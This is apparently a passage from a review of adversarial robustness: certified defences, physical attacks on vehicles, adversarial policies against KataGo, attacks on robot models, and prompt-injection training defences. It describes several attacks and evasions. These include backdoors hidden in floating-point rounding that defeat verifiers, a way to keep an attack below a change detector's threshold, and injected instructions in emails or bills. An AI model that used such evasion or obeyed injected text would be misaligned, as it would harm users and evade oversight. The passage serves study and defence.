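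This certificate takes one ordinary pass through the network, so a car could compute it for every frame. However, L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but usually a loose one. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 give a bound of 1,024, which reduces the safe radius for a margin of 0.7 to about 0.0005. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most.

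Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Training must also produce large margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins has certified radii too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

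Transformers, the networks behind most language models, don't fit this scheme. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their slope, like that of x², grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

Until recently, the networks built this way were also small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with 1 and 2 billion weights, while the earlier ImageNet networks in their comparison had at most 86 million. Their optimiser updates the weights within the set of orthogonal matrices, so training doesn't have to force them back into it at every step. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They proved that a convolution applied to each channel separately preserves distances only if it just shifts the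 image, with or without flipping its sign.

| Dataset | Weights | Straight-line radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows are for different networks, each trained for its own radius. At 36/255, the previous best network had 52.3% clean and 40.7% certified accuracy, so the gain at that radius is mostly in clean accuracy. That network was trained with generated images, which Hu and colleagues did not use. At a radius of 1, the earlier network in their comparison had only 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy. Accuracy was still rising with network width, which is encouraging.

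The 81.7% and the 35.41% for MTL-IBP are not directly comparable because they assume very different attackers. A straight-line radius of 36/255 limits the combined change across the whole picture. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size moves each value by about 0.65/255. An attacker who can move every value by 8/255 can cover a straight-line distance of 1.74, about twelve times as far.

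### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing certifies a network without looking inside it. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the network gives the top answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the vote can't change within a straight-line distance of

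radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 it gives 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible network with that value of p, meaning that no other network with the same p can lose votes faster as an attacker moves the input. This network has a flat boundary with the top answer on one side and every other answer on the other. If 90% of the noisy copies land on the top answer's side, the input is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that distance is 0.64, and an attacker who moves the input that far straight towards the boundary gets a tie.

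Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it and accepts a small chance of error. If 90% of 1,950 copies agree and the accepted chance of error is one in a thousand, the defender can conclude only that p is at least about 0.88, and the radius shrinks to 0.58. Even if all the copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 1.35. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

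In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used smoothing with 2,000 passes per image, 50 to choose the answer and 1,950 to certify it. At that rate, a camera with 30 frames a second would need 60,000 passes a second. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 56.08% at a radius of 0.14. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at nearly the same radius in a single pass. The networks differ in other ways too, but smoothing seems to achieve a higher score by using much more computation.

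Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a check that needs less computation, with 51 passes in all. They tune it on clean images so that, on average, it accepts an answer that an attacker has changed for at most 5% of future inputs. This guarantee is much weaker than a certificate for each image because, like the bound on average loss in distributionally robust optimisation, it protects no particular image.

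Votes can also certify a model against poisoned training data, if each voter learns from a separate part of the data.

### Certificates against stickers

A patch such as a sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so a certificate for small changes doesn't cover it. PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, works with any image classifier. It blanks out square areas of the image with masks, placed so that wherever a patch of a given size lies, at least one mask hides it completely.

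To certify a clean test image, the tester runs the classifier under every single mask and every pair of masks. If all the answers are right, no patch of that size can change the output. At run time, the defence first applies each mask alone:

1. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. One of the masks hides the patch, so the answer must be right.
2. If they disagree, it takes each minority answer and adds every other mask in turn. A wrong answer fails this test, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. An answer that never changes is therefore right, and the defence returns it.
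3. If no minority answer passes, the majority answer is right.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that, on ImageNet, PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

Traffic signs were harder to certify. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested the defence on German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinary classifier, the defence certified only 4.8% of the signs. A mask big enough to hide the patch can also hide the digits on a speed limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With a smaller classifier, the defence certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

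Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on signs with pairs of these masks already applied, often over the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for an undefended classifier. The defended classifier scored 85.7% under real patch attacks, but those attacks targeted the classifier without the defence. An attack adapted to the defence might lower that figure, but not below 60.0% on the same images.

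Certifying one sign takes 666 passes through the classifier. The proof covers only a single square patch, so it doesn't apply to two stickers, one at the top of the sign and one at the bottom. The test used only digital patches and did not include the effects of printing, glare or viewing angle.

### What the proof leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Their simplest example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, so every answer has a certificate even though most are wrong.

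Certified accuracy counts only certified answers that are also correct, but a self-driving car on the road has no correct labels to check its answers against. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, smoothing certified the answers for 70.06% of the images, and 56.08% of the images were both certified and correct. About a fifth of the certified answers were therefore wrong, even without an attacker.

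Cullen and colleagues also stress that adversarial examples can themselves have certificates. Suppose a car receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5. If the attacker can change an image by at most 0.5, the original image lies within that radius and gets the same answer, so the attack achieved nothing. The certificate misleads only if the attacker changed the image by more than 0.5, enough to put it well inside the region of a wrong answer.

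Often there is no reason to think so, as the attacks that rotate a picture showed. The measure of distance matters too. Cullen and colleagues calculate that if an attacker can change all d pixel values, a certificate for straight-line distance r guarantees the answer only for changes of up to r/√d in each value. For a CIFAR-10 image, a certified distance of 36/255 therefore gives a limit of only 0.65/255 per value.

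Publishing certificates can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes attacks that use the certified radius to find adversarial examples closer to the original image, since the attacker can skip the region inside the radius. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only trusted users should see certificates. Secrecy helps only against attackers who lack the model's weights, because a white-box attacker can compute the radius.

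### When the arithmetic breaks the proof

The proofs treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision the answer is 1. Reordering the operations can also change the result from 0 to 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in networks using sums whose results depend on the numerical precision or the order of operations. The result of such a sum can switch the network to different behaviour. In exact real-number arithmetic, the network is harmless, so a verifier that analyses that version finds nothing wrong. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the network that actually ran.

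An attacker must have built the network and know a good deal about the machine it will run on. For an honestly trained network, rounding should matter only when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin. But autonomous systems often use networks that somebody else trained, so the attack is plausible. One remedy is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit that a proof can include.

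The program that issues certificates can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a two-weight network for which an earlier certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, which would mean that no change to the input could alter the output. In fact, the answer flips as the input crosses zero, but the weights were so small that they were lost in rounding. The paper's own certifier, whose code comes with a machine-checked proof, gave a small positive constant.

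A more common fault, according to Brau and colleagues, is underestimating how much a layer stretches distances. A popular estimation method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a number that is too small. If L is 1 but the estimate is 0.9, a margin of 0.7 appears to give a safe radius of 0.55 instead of 0.49. They have a related worry that, because LipNeXt trains in low precision, its constant of 1 depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

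Rounding made results ambiguous even in the verification competition. In earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples whose inputs lay slightly outside the stated set, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly inside the set. A counterexample whose output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but it no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof.

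### Are certificates worth the lost accuracy?

No cleverer attack will ever overturn a certificate, and the long list of broken defences shows why this matters. The argument against certificates comes from the table of CIFAR-10 results, where MTL-IBP at 8/255 has clean accuracy 24 points lower than PGD training and practically the same accuracy under attack.

By a rough calculation, the PGD-trained network still gets more images right overall than the MTL-IBP network is guaranteed to, unless attackers alter more than about 41% of all images. This assumes that attackers defeat the PGD-trained network on every image they alter, which is far worse than any attack has managed. At 2/255 the 41% threshold falls to 13%, because MTL-IBP loses less clean accuracy there.

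Counting images is a fair way to test a photo service, but it suits a car poorly because the attacker may need only one stop sign. For a car, it is more useful to know which answers to rely on. The car could act on certified answers and slow down for the rest, but many ordinary images have no certificate. Smoothing left 30% of the images in the ImageNet test without one, and a car that braked for 30% of its camera frames would itself be a hazard.

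Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still protection, but fear that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent and crowd out other defences. This is an objection more to how people advertise certificates than to the certificates themselves. Stating the clean accuracy, norm and radius beside every certified figure would answer much of it.

For large camera networks facing changes of 8/255 per pixel, certified training currently reduces accuracy too much to be practical. Certification is more practical for small perturbation sets and patches. On the road signs, the whole defence lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points and guaranteed, for 60% of the signs, that no single patch of the stated size can cause an error. A defender can also measure accuracy on the other 40% under the strongest attacks available.

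## Vehicles, robots and game-playing agents under attack

Getting 99% of attacked images right may not be enough for a robot that must make many correct decisions in a row. If a task requires a hundred correct decisions and errors are independent, the robot finishes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per decision, it finishes about 90% of the time. Errors are rarely independent when outputs are actions, and an opponent can cause them at the worst moments.

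### How errors add up over a journey

A policy's mistakes change what it observes next. A driving policy that learned by copying a human driver might err on 0.1% of steps. On a trip of 100 steps, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1 if the policy always recovers at once. If an error takes the car somewhere the human never went and the policy can't recover, each error spoils about half the trip on average, and the expected number rises to about 5. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that when a policy is trained by imitation, the expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of the trip's length.

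An attacker can also choose when to act. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, needs 15 metres to stop, and brakes when its measured distance to a junction falls below 20 metres. An attacker who can add 6 metres to the reading delays the braking until the true distance is 14 metres, which is too late. The attack lasts 0.4 seconds, which at 30 frames a second is 12 of the 18,000 frames in a ten-minute drive. The system that measures distance could therefore be right on 99.9% of frames and the car would still crash.

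Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, argue for this reason that robustness is a property of an agent interacting with its surroundings over time, and that errors spread from perception to decisions to movement. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they attack only image classifiers in their experiments. The braking example supports it, though, because certifying each frame would help only if the certificates covered the few frames that matter.

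### Stickers, posters and projected signs

An attack on a physical object has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. Attackers therefore optimise one pattern over many simulated views, as in the expectation over transformation method.

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier identify it as a different sign of their choice. This worked in all of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The classifier only had to identify the sign, but a car must also find it in the scene. In the same year, Song and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, an object detector. Outdoors, it missed the stop sign in 72.5% of frames when a printed poster covered the sign and in 63.5% when stickers were used instead.

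A system that misses a sign in 72.5% of frames may still detect it in the others. Ningfei Wang and colleagues published the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems in 2025. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they didn't generalise, and overall success was much lower than earlier work had suggested. A major reason seems to be that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory once they have detected it.

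Memory helps against some attacks and hurts against others. Suppose a car gets 20 looks at a stop sign and needs to see it once. If the looks were independent, the poster would hide the sign in all 20 about once in 600 approaches. But an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success. A fake sign that fools the detector in just 10% of frames would get through 88% of the time. (Real frames aren't independent, so a poster that works well at every distance would do much better than this.)

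Nassi and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of attack on commercial products in 2020. They embedded a road sign for a split second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. In response, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped suddenly in the road, and a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, issued false notifications. The attacker needs no access to the car or a physical road sign, and a brief image leaves little evidence.

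Adversarial training helps detectors, provided the training attacks resemble the real ones. Li and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on small adversarial patches combined with faint changes across the whole image. Against one adversarial texture, a pattern that covers an object's surface, detection accuracy was 29.7% higher than with earlier defences, although the training had used no such textures. This result is encouraging, but it measures detection in images, not how often a car with that detector would stop.

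Another approach is to find the patch and remove it. *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025) describes SpaNN, a detector that looks for regions that produce unusually strong activity inside the vision network. Older methods used one fixed cut-off for "unusually strong", so an attacker could design a patch that stayed just below it. SpaNN tries many cut-offs and examines how the regions change between them. It doesn't require the number or size of the patches in advance, and it remained effective against patches designed to evade it. A companion method then paints over the suspicious regions and leaves images unchanged if no patch is detected.

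Many scenes are dangerous without a patch, because an ordinary object in an odd position under poor light can be enough to mislead a network. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) therefore replaced the usual perturbation set with a program that renders scenes. Between 13 and 69 numbers control the layout, lighting, shapes and poses. During training, a search algorithm looks for settings on which the network does badly, and the network trains on those scenes together with random ones. The program supplies the correct label for every scene it renders, so large changes don't cause labelling problems. However, it must avoid impossible scenes, such as a chair with only its legs visible.

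Nugent and Deng tested the networks on finding chairs and estimating human poses and the slope of surfaces, with up to 150 million attempts to find bad scenes. The worst error found was 2.11 times smaller on average than after training on random scenes alone. They can't tell whether their search found the true worst case, so this is an empirical result, like robust accuracy. They also tested no vehicle or robot. For a car, though, a set of possible scenes seems to describe the danger much better than a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel.

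### Planning for the worst at every step

A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice. In state s, the agent takes action a, receives reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′). A robust Markov decision process replaces these known probabilities with a set P(s, a), and the agent maximises its total reward under the worst probabilities in the set:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) }

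V(s) is the best total reward the agent can guarantee from state s, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The formula works backwards from later states to earlier ones, as in an ordinary decision process.

It relies on an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the worst case be chosen separately for every state and action. Suppose a robot must cross a tiled corridor and then a rubber one. On damp days it slips on the tiles 10% of the time and never on the rubber, and on dry days the reverse is true. It therefore gets through with probability 90% in either weather. A rectangular set also includes trips on which the tiles are damp and the rubber is dry, even though the two corridors share the same weather, so the guarantee falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

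The rectangularity assumption is too pessimistic for ordinary weather, but appropriate if an opponent can wet the tiles and dust the rubber. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that without this assumption, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

Attacks that change what the agent observes but not the world itself, as in the braking example, require a different model. Zhang and colleagues introduced one in 2020, called the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The true state is s, but the policy observes ν(s), which the attacker picks from a set of states close to s. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), while the environment responds to that action from s. For the car, s might be 14 metres and ν(s) 20 metres.

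When the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process whose reward is the victim's loss, so standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) can train the attacker. Defence is harder, because Zhang and colleagues showed that no policy that reacts only to the current observation may be best from every starting state. Memory can help. For example, a car that measured 21 metres a moment ago can flag a new reading as suspect if it has hardly changed.

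### Training against a learned opponent

Exact solutions are infeasible for robots with cameras, so researchers train an opponent alongside the policy. Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. One network controls a simulated robot, and another pushes parts of its body with limited force and earns reward when the robot fails. The two take turns learning. The resulting policies also coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained without an opponent.

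Zhang and colleagues later used the same alternating training with an opponent that alters observations. Training an opponent takes a lot of extra simulation. In 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed estimating the policy's worst-case reward directly instead. As with adversarially trained classifiers, the resulting policies may still fail against a different opponent.

An attacker can also interfere with an agent's actions. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents trained by self-play, mostly on small poker games, and let an adversary remove some of their available actions. Targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531. The victims didn't recover with longer training. The harm came from removing a few options at important decisions, so the number of actions an agent has left is a poor measure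 of its safety. A robot with a jammed gripper or a blocked communication channel might face a similar problem, although the experiments covered only games and other simple environments.

Certificates on total reward do exist. Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended randomised smoothing to whole episodes in 2021, by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation. If the policy succeeds with probability p under the noise alone, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

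Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and B limits the Euclidean norm of all the attacker's changes over the episode, taken together. The proof covers attackers who watch the episode as it unfolds and decide each change along the way, including those who wait for the right moment.

If p = 0.99, σ = 0.2 and the attacker can change each observation by at most 0.02, then over 100 steps B is 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, and the policy is guaranteed to succeed at least 91% of the time. Over 1,000 steps the guarantee drops to 20%, and over 10,000 steps it is practically zero. The policy may still succeed on a long journey, but the proof gives no useful guarantee that it will.

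### Noticing an attack in progress

An attack on an agent usually starts after the agent has begun operating, so the other agents in its team can watch for a change in its behaviour. Dán treats this as detecting the change as quickly as possible without too many false alarms. A classic method keeps a running total. For each observed action, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability under attack to its probability in normal operation, and it never lets the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

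Suppose a vehicle normally brakes on 10% of steps, but on 40% when under attack. Each braking step adds ln 4, or 1.39, to a running total, and every other step subtracts 0.41. Under attack the total rises by about 0.31 a step on average, so it takes roughly 13 steps to reach the alarm threshold of 4. But an attacker who knows the method can make the vehicle brake on only 15% of steps. The total then tends to fall, so the alarm will rarely sound.

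Real detectors don't know in advance how an attacked agent will behave, so Dán describes versions in which each agent learns to predict its teammates' normal actions and reacts when those actions become improbable. An attacker with access to the predictors and thresholds can still train a policy that does as much harm as possible while staying below them, so detection limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

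Detecting an attack is not enough to win games either. In one of Dán's comparisons, a team trained with a standard method won no games under attack, the best robustly trained team won 35%, and a team that detected the attack and responded won 36%. An "oracle" version, presumably one that knew at once which agent was compromised, won 75%. Better detection could therefore improve results more than the robust training methods tested there.

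### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. The game ought to be a good setting for building a robust agent, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the best programs are far stronger than any human. These programs also learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent in every training game.

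KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then examines possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and more visits give stronger play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. They assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights.

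The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used for KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

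Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond human strength. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

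The adversary beats KataGo but plays Go badly, losing even to human amateurs whom KataGo beats. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, Pelrine exploited a top KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

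### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding cyclic positions to the training games in December 2022. At first only 0.08% of games included them, and later a few tenths of a percent did. This worked against the original adversary, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then attacked newer versions and tested two further defences.

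One defence was repeated adversarial training. For nine rounds, researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest against itself. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu and others had suspected that convolutions caused KataGo to misjudge large rings.

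| Victim | Old attack wins | New attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | under 5% at 256 visits | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

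The two figures for the nine-round network come from different adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games had never played any of the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the victim's compute, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary that won 42% at 65,536 visits came from the final round of the adversarial training and had used 26% of the victim's compute.

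Nearly all of the successful attacks used rings, which varied in size and shape in ways a human would hardly notice. The exception was a "gift" attack on the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

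Wu explained in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that training KataGo on some ring positions did not teach it about the others because the number of different positions is enormous. The ring can be large or small, the group inside can be safe or doomed, and each side can have more or less room before capture. Ordinary Go has just as many kinds of fight, but self-play explores those well. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets little practice with them, and an adversary needs to find only one kind that still works.

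In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The original adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 23.91% against the mixed one. This suggests that network design does matter. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every defence in the table also seemed to work until someone trained a new adversary against it.

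KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Given the vision transformer's losses, there is little reason to expect the switch alone to fix the problem.

### Skill and the worst case

Self-play made KataGo very strong against opponents that play well but left it weak against one that plays badly in a particular way. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops far short of that.

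A match in July 2026 shows the difference between the two kinds of strength. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, against 20 seconds per move for KataGo, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first person to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had already beaten it. The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory, with no sign of a ring. Pelrine, by contrast, could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win with the ring trick.

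Agents of similar average strength can also differ in how well they resist exploitation. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents that were closely matched against each other in a card game were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The result comes from one training run per defence, so the exact gap may not be reliable.

The defences did raise the compute needed for a successful attack, and more search reduced nearly every adversary's win rate. Stopping a known attack also took relatively little compute. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues think that a faster way of finding varied attacks might eventually allow KataGo to learn them all. They also suggest training against a whole population of different players, or letting the victim keep learning during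 an attack. Continued learning would break an important assumption of these experiments, that the attacker can practise without limit against a copy that never changes.

That assumption is realistic for a product with fixed software that an attacker can buy, but it isn't always necessary. Pelrine's trick also worked against Leela Zero, a different Go program, and the original adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero without practising against it. Defending a car or a robot would be harder than defending a Go program, because the attacker isn't limited to placing stones.

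### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output arm movements. So far, researchers have run most attacks on these models in simulation, where they can make thousands of attempts without breaking anything.

Taowen Wang and colleagues placed a small, colourful patch in a robot's camera view, optimised either to make the robot's arm move erratically or to push it along a path the attacker chose. The patch reduced the success rate by up to 100% in simulated tasks. They also showed that the attack can work with a physical patch.

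Jones and colleagues (2025) attacked the instruction given to the robot, adapting methods for finding text that makes chatbots break their rules. The text they found could make common models produce any action available to the robot. The attacker adds it once, at the start, and its effect often lasts for many steps. Attacks on chatbots usually aim for a harmful answer, but a robot's action can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, so a filter that looks only for harmful words would miss the attack.

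These models can also fail without an attacker. Fei and colleagues (2025) made modest changes to the camera angle, the arm's starting position and other details of a standard set of simulated tasks, and the success rate fell from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference, apparently because the models often ignored them. Such a model may have memorised the tasks, so a high score on the original test is weak evidence of how it would behave in a kitchen.

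Robust training has begun to help. Guo and colleagues (2025) developed RobustVLA, which trains the model against the most damaging noise in its actions and teaches it to act consistently when its inputs change in ways that don't affect the task. The method automatically spends more training time on the most harmful kinds of disturbance. Across 17 kinds of disturbance in simulation, the success rate rose by 12.6 percentage points with one underlying model and 10.4 with another. On a real robot arm with few training demonstrations, it rose by 65.6 points.

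The hardware result is impressive, but the tests used a fixed list of disturbances. An attacker who knew how RobustVLA works could optimise a new patch against it, much as the Go researchers developed new attacks against each new version of KataGo.

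## Training language-model agents against hostile instructions

A robot's written instructions usually come from its owner, but a software agent built on a language model also reads text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and documents. It may obey instructions in that text.

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in material an agent should only read as data. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's emails, and one email contains an instruction to write the summary as a limerick. If the user gets a limerick, the injection worked. A real attacker would want something worse, such as a copy of the user's private emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that current models don't perfectly distinguish instructions they should trust from data they should only read.

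In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but an agent that encounters an injection should ignore it and finish the user's task. A defence therefore also fails if it makes the agent abandon that task.

### Why text has no natural perturbation set

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a pixel's value by a small amount, such as 8/255 of its range, but can only replace a token with another, and a single replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The attacker can also add text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹²⁵ possible strings of 25 tokens, and a web page can hold thousands of tokens.

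A defender could limit how many tokens an attacker may add, but any limit would be arbitrary. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, point out that limits on pixel changes have a natural justification, because large changes visibly distort the picture. A long passage of added text, however, may go unnoticed on a page that only an agent reads.

Meaning doesn't supply a limit either. "Send the report to the accountant" is a proper instruction if the user wrote it and mere data if it appears in a forwarded email. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, separates attacks by what they change:

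- **Tool hijack.** The agent takes an action the user never asked for, such as sending an email.
- **Parameter manipulation.** The agent does the task it was meant to do, but with a detail the attacker chose, such as a different account number.
- **Delegated authority.** The user told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, and the attacker wrote some of them.

In Russinovich's simulated banking tasks, the attack that succeeded was a false item on a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. The item contained no instruction, so a model that ignored every instruction in its data would still have paid it.

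Threat models for prompt injection usually specify where the attacker can write but don't restrict what they write. The worst case is then a maximum over all possible text, a set far too large to search.

### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ, a defence presented in 2025, trains a model to respect a boundary between instructions and data. The method has three steps:

1. Reserve special tokens to mark the boundary, and filter them out of incoming data so that an attacker can't forge it.
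2. Collect ordinary examples, and insert extra instructions into the data part of some of them.
3. Train the model to answer the real instruction in every case.

SecAlign keeps the boundary and the filter but gives the model two answers to each injected input. The preferred answer y⁺ follows the user, and the rejected answer y⁻ follows the injection. Training uses direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

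−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the plain summary and divides the limerick's by 100, the loss falls to 0.46 with β = 0.1. StruQ only raises the probability of the right answer, whereas SecAlign also lowers the probability of the wrong one.

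StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero. The usual automated attack, GCG, adds a string of tokens and repeatedly replaces one of them, using gradients to shortlist the replacements. It still succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign.

Pandya and colleagues found that GCG's search did about as well without gradients as with them. They built a white-box attack that instead increases the model's attention to the injected instruction. Attention is the part of the network that determines how strongly each token influences the others. The attack succeeded against SecAlign in 75% of cases on one model and 57% on another. The attacker could add up to 25 tokens, only slightly more than the 20 in SecAlign's own tests, and success generally rose as the limit increased to 35.

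Their attacker knew the model's weights and the user's entire request, an assumption they concede is often unrealistic. But the result shows that GCG's failure was weak evidence of robustness, just as a stalled gradient attack is weak evidence that an image classifier is robust.

### Training against attacks on hidden states

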